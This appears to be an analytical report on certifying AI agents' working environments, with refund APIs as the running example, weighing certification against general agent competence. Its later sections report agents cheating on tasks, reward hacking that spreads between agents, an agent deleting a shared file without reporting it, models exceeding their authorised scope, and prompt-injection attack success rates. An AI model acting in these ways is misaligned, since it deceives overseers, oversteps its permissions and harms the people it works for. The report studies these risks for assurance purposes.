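The profile's overall level is the lowest level among its four parts, so thorough tests of the controls can't make up for an untested domain. Some failures block a profile regardless of the average score, which fixes the problem with the 50 wrong payments.

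Hsu and colleagues also judge human approval by what reviewers do. If the rules require a person to approve every action but the logs show reviewers approve everything reflexively, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. A bank can test its reviewers by inserting wrong proposals and blocking any they approve. On the refund desk, a manager who catches 60 of 100 planted errors would provide much weaker protection than the written policy implies.

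In both worked examples, the profile expires after a month, or sooner if there is a material change. The proposal is a working draft and has no trial results. Its first planned test is whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words.

A separate document, the Platform Baseline Profile, comes closest to certifying an environment. At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees build agents on a shared platform. The baseline profile would set limits that apply to every agent there, such as a maximum refund of $500, and the platform would have to enforce them in software. A single refund above $500 would disprove the claim that agents can't exceed that limit. An assessor could examine the platform once, and every agent's profile could refer to the result. If the platform's profile became invalid, all the agents' profiles would become invalid too. The baseline profile covers only the limits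 on what agents can do and doesn't assess how well they do it.

Levy and Berger describe an agent that staff built in an aerospace company's legal department. When asked, nobody could say how they would know if it had stopped working correctly. For continuous assurance, Levy and Berger propose a readiness contract, a list of conditions that software checks on a schedule or after a change. For example, the agent's data sources must be available and current, its tools must return the expected fields, and somebody must still be responsible for it.

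A prototype auditor built on a chatbot gave the expected answer in all six test scenarios. The researchers wrote both the scenarios and the answers, so this shows only that the idea can work. The auditor reports "unknown" when it lacks evidence, instead of assuming the environment is safe. But its own tools and model can change too, and nothing automatically checks the auditor.

### What test results leave out

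A certifier who only counts completed tasks can miss many problems. Huang examined 456 recorded runs of customer-service agents on a telecoms benchmark. The benchmark's outcome check flagged 231 runs. Adding a check of the company's rules raised the total to 391, checking whether the agent's reasons still held raised it to 401, and a warning system raised it to 407. Some of these flags may be false alarms, but others were clearly correct. In one run, an agent restored a phone line after reading that the line's contract had ended, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

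The other 49 runs may contain faults that none of the checks could detect. A check outside the model can enforce a prohibition but can't make the agent take a step it has forgotten, such as testing a line after each repair. Certifiers could therefore verify prohibitions mainly by inspecting the environment, but would need to test the agent for whether it performs its duties.

### A certificate for the refund API

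Suppose an independent body certifies version 4.2 of the refund API for six months. The certificate names the company that runs the API and covers refunds of up to $500 made by agents. The time limits in the table are invented.

| Part of the certificate | Requirement for the refund API | Counterpart at an airport |
|---|---|---|
| Interface conformance | The API returns the documented fields and rejects incomplete requests | ILS beams stay within published limits |
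| Permission tests | The API refuses $500.01, another customer's charge and an expired token, and counts every key toward the daily limit | Stop bars and locked gates keep traffic out of protected areas |
| Monitoring | Software attempts a forbidden refund on a dummy account every five minutes and warns agents if it succeeds | Monitors shut off a faulty ILS signal |
| Incident reporting | The company tells affected customers within a day and the certifier within an hour | Controllers report equipment faults to crews |
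| Change notice | The company gives 90 days' notice before changing fields, limits or defaults | The FAA warned pilots that new LED lamps might affect infrared cameras |
| Safe stop | An agent can cancel an unsent refund and look up the result of a lost request | The airport keeps a zone clear for aircraft that go around |

The certifier can test the first two parts directly, but incident reporting and change notice depend on the company's staff. The certifier could look at past reports, or stage an incident and time the response.

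The certificate also needs a list of exclusions, which here would include whether the billing records are correct and whether a customer deserves a refund. In the examples from Hsu and colleagues, the profile's list of exclusions is longer than the claim itself.

These controls would work with any agent. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends similar ones for organisations that deal with strangers' agents. The service should check who runs the agent and what its user allowed, then apply its own limits and issue a receipt. Joint certification would also require evidence that the agent works well within those limits.

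### The number of assessments

Approving every pair of m agents and n environments takes m × n assessments. If certifiers instead assess each agent and each environment once against a shared standard, they need about m + n. With 200 refund agents and 1,000 refund APIs, that is 1,200 assessments instead of 200,000. At $10,000 per assessment, the cost falls from $2 billion to $12 million, plus the cost of writing the standard.

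Updates widen the gap. Suppose each agent changes four times a year and each API twice. With pairwise approval, each new agent version needs 1,000 assessments and each new API version needs 200, for a total of 1.2 million a year. With a shared standard, the total is 2,800.

The cheaper scheme is valid only under certain conditions:

- The standard covers everything in the environment that the agent's safety depends on. The aviation standards failed this test when 5G arrived.
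- Every certified environment stays within the standard's limits.
- The agent is safe throughout those limits. If the standard allows an API to take up to 30 seconds to reply, the certifier has to test the agent with slow replies as well as fast ones.
- Certified parts don't become dangerous in combination. An agent connected to a refund API and a separate credit API could compensate the same customer twice while staying within both limits.

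The category a standard covers also has to be narrow enough for the standard to be testable. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that aviation regulators certify a particular design against specific requirements, and that no standard method covers every kind of vehicle. A standard for refund desks seems feasible, but one for "AI agents" in general would probably be too vague to test.

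Hsu and colleagues only partly accept the shortcut. They allow banks to reuse evidence about common parts but want a profile for every deployed combination, because combining parts can create new ways to fail. Their platform profile reduces the work by letting software generate most of the simplest profiles. Aviation also makes exceptions, such as testing individual aircraft models at runways with very uneven ground in front of them.

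Even if 1% of the 200,000 pairs needed their own assessment, the total would be only 3,200 assessments. Certifiers could also check the standard by testing 300 pairs chosen at random. If none failed, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all pairs would fail the same test.

### Keeping certificates current

Frequent updates make the agent's certificate harder to maintain than the API's. A one-month certificate could expire before the company had collected enough trials to show that the agent's failure rate was low, while the company could rerun the API's permission tests within minutes of an update.

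Feng and colleagues would allow a faster renewal after a minor change. Hsu and colleagues want to group changes by whether they cancel a profile, require a partial retest, or require no retest, but they haven't settled which changes belong in each group. They also suggest revoking profiles automatically after a fixed number of days unless there is new evidence. This would be safer when a supplier changes a model without telling the company, but it would also stop some agents that still worked.

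### Who would do the certifying, and who would pay?

Several organisations already sell or develop related services. BSI would assess high-risk biometric systems, the performance of language models and the management of product risks, according to Singal (2026) in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The Responsible AI Institute runs TrustX, which includes a public registry, and says that U.S. Bank and NatWest are founding members of its working group on banking and commerce. In September 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation began offering a certificate in MCP that tests people's knowledge of the protocol, not the servers they build.

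Companies usually pay their own certifiers, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may lose customers. TRUSTe's neglected checks show how serious this problem can be. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their highest level depends on rules nobody has written yet for qualifying assessors and avoiding conflicts of interest.

A regulator could assign certifiers at random, or have a second certifier repeat some of the work. Suppose a certifier can save $10,000 by skipping the tests for a certificate, and a second certifier rechecks 5% of its certificates and always detects skipped tests. The fine would have to be above $200,000 for the expected penalty to exceed the saving. The threat of losing its licence would probably deter a certifier more, if the regulator was willing to revoke it.

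Independent bodies authorised by the government seem the most plausible certifiers, as in American health care. They can hire specialists and work across many companies, and the government can check their work and remove those that do it badly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explores how the British government could support a high-quality market for independent assurance.

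### Who is liable for a wrong payment?

Suppose an API update removes the $500 refund limit, the agent accepts a false claim, and the company refunds $900, which the customer may already have spent. The API's supplier could blame the agent, the agent's maker could blame the missing limit, and the company could point to both certificates.

Some laws help determine who could certify an agent's environment by assigning liability for the agent's errors. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* gives an example from a trial run at a Vietnamese bank, in which an agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Under Vietnam's money-laundering law, the bank would be liable for a missed match, not the software vendor.

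A similar rule for refunds could make the operator compensate anyone harmed, then let it recover the money from whichever supplier broke a guarantee. The injured person would not have to work out whose software failed. The certificates would record what each party had promised, and the logs would show which promise was broken. If every party had kept its promises but the standard had missed a danger, the operator would bear the loss, which would give it a reason to look for gaps in the standard.

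### Small companies

Certification often costs about the same however much a company uses its system. If it costs $100,000 a year, a company that issues 200 refunds a day pays about $1.37 per refund, while one that issues five a day pays about $55, more than the average refund of $40.

Small companies could avoid most of this by using a large provider's certified API, which already has limits in place. But that would make them more dependent on the provider, and a defect in its platform would affect all of them at once. Hsu and colleagues suggest that shared benchmarks could help banks that can't afford to evaluate agents themselves, though they expect benchmarking to be the most expensive kind of evidence to produce.

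Large companies also have more staff to send to standards meetings, and may write requirements that match what they already do. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that two American banking groups had asked NIST for voluntary guidance that didn't favour any technology, and for a "nutrition label" approach to disclosure. Voluntary rules wouldn't force small companies to pay for compliance, but large customers could still refuse to deal with anyone who lacked the label. A standard could reduce large companies' advantage by specifying results, such as refusing a $501 refund, without requiring a particular product or a large compliance department.

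### What the law already requires

No country appears to require a certificate for the environment of a general-purpose software agent. The American program for health record software comes close, but its designers had ordinary apps in mind.

Driving has the most developed rules for automated systems. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how regulators approve the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system and must monitor and report how their vehicles perform in use. The automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

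Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft of those rules required manufacturers to describe the operational design domain, including the locations, roads, weather and lighting. A related draft regulation on vehicle approval will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months, according to a United Nations notice (2026). China's mandatory standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

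These rules put the main duties on the vehicle's maker. They are closer to approving an agent for use within stated conditions than to the aviation scheme, in which the airport needs its own approval. The owners of the roads a car uses may have guaranteed nothing about them, so the car must detect for itself when it has left its domain.

Financial rules are less settled. Vietnam's AI law classifies AI in banking and insurance as high-risk, and companies have until September 2027 to comply. In July 2026, Singapore's financial regulator and industry partners published a model for checking an agent's identity, authority and limits before each action, but it isn't a certification scheme. US bank regulators excluded AI agents from their guidance on model risk in April 2026 and left banks to rely on their broader risk management. An American bank that wanted a certificate for its refund API would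 therefore have to find its own assessor and agree with them on what to test.

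## Would more capable agents make certified environments unnecessary?

Most places where agents work will never be certified. A user might ask an agent to renew a parking permit on a small town's website and then find a plumber, and nobody will pay an assessor to examine the sites it uses. If agents become competent enough to handle such jobs safely, certified environments may be only a temporary aid.

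### The case for general competence

Improving a model is cheaper than improving every environment it works in. If certifying a website cost $10,000, certifying a million of them would cost $10 billion, and assessors would have to recertify the sites whenever they changed. A better model works better on all of them as soon as its developer releases it.

Agents can also reach most software already, because nearly every business program has a screen interface. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) describes "computer use" as a hallmark of that model, which tries to operate a computer as a person would. Bechard and colleagues' agents completed about as many office tasks through a browser as through an API, so the main drawback of using the browser was cost.

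The computer scientist Rich Sutton made the best-known historical argument for general methods in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built human knowledge into their programs, but general methods that used more computing power eventually did better. General methods may also beat specialised tool lists for agents, since Bechard and colleagues' agents did far better when they could write their own API requests. But Sutton's examples concern how a program gets its abilities, not what it is allowed to do with them, and a chess program must follow the rules of chess even if it works out its own strategy.

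Certification can also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford it more easily than small ones. An agent that can use any shop's ordinary website gives small shops without a certificate a chance to compete.

A list of permissions doesn't cover how a refund agent should answer a customer who is cancelling a dead parent's subscription, and a sensible agent wouldn't need a list to know.

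### Progress in using computers

OSWorld, a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, gives agents tasks in ordinary desktop programs and websites. People completed 72.4% of the original tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% on a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in September 2025. By June 2026 about ten models had passed the human figure, according to gentic.news, and Claude Opus 4.7 led with 82.8%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on 1 August and Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2%.

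Fable 5 worked from the screen alone, without an accessibility tree or the ability to act by writing code. This is strong evidence that agents can use software nobody adapted for them. However, the result comes from a single run, and the human figure comes from the uncorrected version of the test. XLANG Lab had to fix more than 300 problems in the test environment, including ambiguous tasks and websites that had changed, before it could measure the agents properly.

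OSWorld 2.0 is much harder than the original OSWorld. Each of its 108 tasks takes a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Steel.dev reports that an average task takes about 318 tool calls, compared with about 30 in the original. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

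The benchmark reports both the share of tasks completed in full and a partial score based on checkpoints. An average task has about 27 checkpoints. OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is probably the partial score, because Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* notes that the GPT-5.6 result was one. The two measures can differ widely. An Alibaba model had a partial score of 21.5% but finished only three of the 108 tasks, or 2.8%. A refund agent that cancelled a subscription but didn't issue the refund would also earn partial credit under this kind of scoring.

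Agents are also getting better in unfamiliar surroundings. ARC-AGI-3 puts them in abstract turn-based games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Its score depended on the harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with a neutral harness instead of OpenAI's own. The harness is part of the agent, so this result doesn't show that agents need specially prepared environments. But a certificate that named only the model would leave out the harness, which changed the score by 37 percentage points.

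These benchmarks, like most of the interface experiments, provide little evidence about what an agent does when somebody lies to it or when the goal requires a permission it doesn't have.

### Does reliability rise with capability?

An agent can succeed more often and still be hard to rely on. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, defined 12 metrics to measure the difference, in four groups:

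- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks a rule, and how little harm it does when it does.

For consistency of results, they ran each task several times and calculated

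C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded on a given task. Suppose two refund agents each handle 60% of tickets correctly. If one always succeeds on the same 60% and always fails on the rest, p is 1 or 0 for every ticket, and C is 1. If the other has a 60% chance on every ticket, C is only 0.04. The company could learn which tickets to keep away from the first agent, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

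The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. Rabanser and colleagues report it separately from overall reliability, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The first version appeared in February 2026. The updated one reports results for 15 models on two benchmarks. The models were released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used the 26 airline tasks that an earlier review had found free of errors. Each model did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, injected faults into 20% of tool calls, and changed the names and formats of data.

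Over those two years the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, which would support the case for structured environments. But the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and subject, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

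Other results weaken part of the case for certified interfaces. Most models handled failed tools and changed data formats well, so an interface that guaranteed only a stable format might add little. Rewording users' requests caused more trouble, and certifiers can't control how users word their requests.

The newest models broke fewer rules, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation for all models. An API can catch some of these, such as a refund larger than the original charge. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they could do a task in more ways.

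One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of an agent that never makes mistakes, but point out that current agents are far from that. Their study doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so reliability may have improved faster since then.

### Cheating

An agent that can do a task may still cheat at it. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios across 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table combines Gray Swan's published rates with others reported in a Ukrainian news article, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

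| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Every model faced the same scenarios, so the differences come from the agents. This supports the competence position, because replacing the worst model with the best would prevent almost 99% of the cheating without changing the environment. The leading models may also have improved quickly. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had found that all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated and that most wouldn't admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). However, the two tests are too different to compare directly.

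The tracker doesn't measure how much a better environment would have helped. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Storage that refused to delete files in use would have stopped any of the 20 models from doing this. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang told five leading models to cheat and found that one fixed policy on their tool calls prevented about 79% of successful cheats, though the rest still got through. Dang works for a security vendor, which has an interest in the result.

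*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the concern that the same models may do worse things when more is at stake. Other agents' behaviour can also make them more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

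The models were the same in each comparison, so the environment made the difference here. A company that runs many refund agents could keep rejected work out of the record the agents share. It should also be wary of a low cheating rate measured on one agent working alone.

### Performance on real work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers six models tested in November, none of which met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of capability.

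Better environments would probably not have fixed most of these failures. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, and changing permissions or interfaces does not give a model better ideas. A second copy of a model is also not a safe substitute for a human reviewer, because the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

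The models also rank differently in the Epoch and Gray Swan results. Fable 5.2 did much better work than GPT-6.2 Astra but cheated about five times as often, so a company can't assume the most capable model is the safest.

### What competence can't supply

Better agents should make fewer of the mistakes that a careful employee with the same information would avoid. They should misread fewer dates, plan long jobs better and recover more often when a request fails. Other failures would remain even if an agent reasoned perfectly, because the agent would still lack something that reasoning can't provide.

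Being more capable does not give an agent more authority. If company policy leaves refunds above $500 to a manager, even a very capable agent has no right to issue one. It is more likely to realise this and ask, but the company has to provide a manager who answers.

False data from a trusted source can also mislead a more capable agent. If the billing system wrongly records a failed payment as successful, the agent may refund money the company never received. It might think to check the bank's records, but it can do so only if it has access to them.

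More capable agents can make conflicts of interest worse. If a shop's agent negotiates with a customer's agent, improving the shop's agent may cost the customer more. Somebody has to set the terms for both sides, such as a right to cancel within 14 days.

The limit is clearest when an agent can't verify identity. Suppose 1,000 people send the same message asking to move a refund to a new card, and 50 of them are impostors. If everything the agent can see is identical across the requests, no agent can tell the impostors from the genuine customers. It can pay all 1,000 and lose 50 refunds to thieves, or refuse all 1,000 and turn away 950 genuine customers. A code sent to the phone number on file would separate most of them, but the environment has to offer that check and the agent has to use it. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's agent skips the identity check because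 the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is genuine, but anyone who guessed a reference could have got past the agent the same way.

Defending against attackers takes both a better agent and a better environment. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, the company tested 13 models against more than 272,000 prompt-injection attacks, and every model failed at least once. In its November 2026 contest, attempts to break the most resistant model's safeguards succeeded 0.3% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 1,000 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the environment locked the attacker out after ten attempts, the chance would be about 3%.

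### Should limits loosen as agents improve?

Strict limits leave more of a better agent's ability unused. If the agent judges $700 refunds as well as a manager does, sending each one to a manager only delays the customer. Aviation regulators have similarly used operational credit to relax particular requirements for better-equipped aircraft.

On the other hand, people give better agents more to do. Suppose an agent makes 200 refunds a day averaging $40 and gets 1% of them wrong, which costs $80 a day. Its successor is ten times as accurate, so the company trusts it with 2,000 payments a day averaging $200. It still makes two mistakes a day, but they now cost $400.

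Stronger agents can also find ways around a barrier that held weaker ones, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. It is unclear whether better judgement makes up for this, because a new model can look safer than its predecessor in one test and more dangerous in another. One OpenAI test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than its predecessors in simulated tests with some safeguards switched off.

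Whether a company should relax a limit as agents improve depends on why the limit exists. It can relax limits that make up for poor judgement, such as a manager's approval for each refund above $500, once the agent has a good record on that kind of decision. It should keep limits that cap the total loss or block the agent from other people's systems, and retest them whenever a stronger model arrives. A certificate for an isolated network should name the strongest model used to test whether an agent could get out.

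### Which tasks need a certified environment?

Certification pays for itself in a given year if

n × d × c > F

where n is the number of jobs, d is the reduction in the chance of a harmful error on each job, c is the cost of such an error and F is the yearly cost of certification. A desk that makes 200 refunds a day makes 73,000 a year. If certification prevents a $40 error in 1% of them, it saves $29,200, which would not cover a yearly cost of $100,000. A hospital agent that changes 10,000 drug doses a year could justify the same cost easily. If certification prevented one serious error per 1,000 changes, and each cost $50,000, it would save $500,000.

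The case for certifying the refund desk's API is stronger if 100 companies share it, because each then pays $1,000. Rare, large losses matter too, but the company can prevent many of them with an ordinary, uncertified spending limit.

Most agent errors that users report are small. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as negligible or minor, and 121, or 3.4%, as irreversible or critical. People choose what to report, so these shares may not hold for agents in general, but they suggest concentrating the strictest controls on a few actions.

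| Task | Frequency | Cost of an error | Reversibility | Openness | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing products | Occasional | Low | Easy until the user buys | Any website | A competent agent that can't pay |
| Sorting support tickets | Thousands a day | Low | Easy | Narrow | A competent agent and spot checks |
| Issuing refunds | Hundreds a day | Low each, high in bulk | Hard after payment | Narrow | A permissioned API, certified if many companies share it |
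| Writing software | Daily | Low in a test copy, high in live use | Easy in a test copy | Fairly open | A competent agent in an isolated copy, with checks before release |
| Changing drug doses | Frequent | Very high | The record is easy to correct, but the patient may already be harmed | Narrow | Joint certification and a clinician's approval |
| Negotiating an unusual contract | Rare | High | Hard after signing | Very open | A person who makes the final decision |

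Contracts are the hardest case, because they vary too much to certify and the stakes are too high to leave them to an agent's judgement. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. Such an agent could draft the contract and flag the risks, leaving a person to sign.

Many open tasks also have a narrow, irreversible step that a company can separate from the rest. A shopping agent can look for shoes on any website, certified or not, if it has to pay through a service that checks the price and the user's permission.
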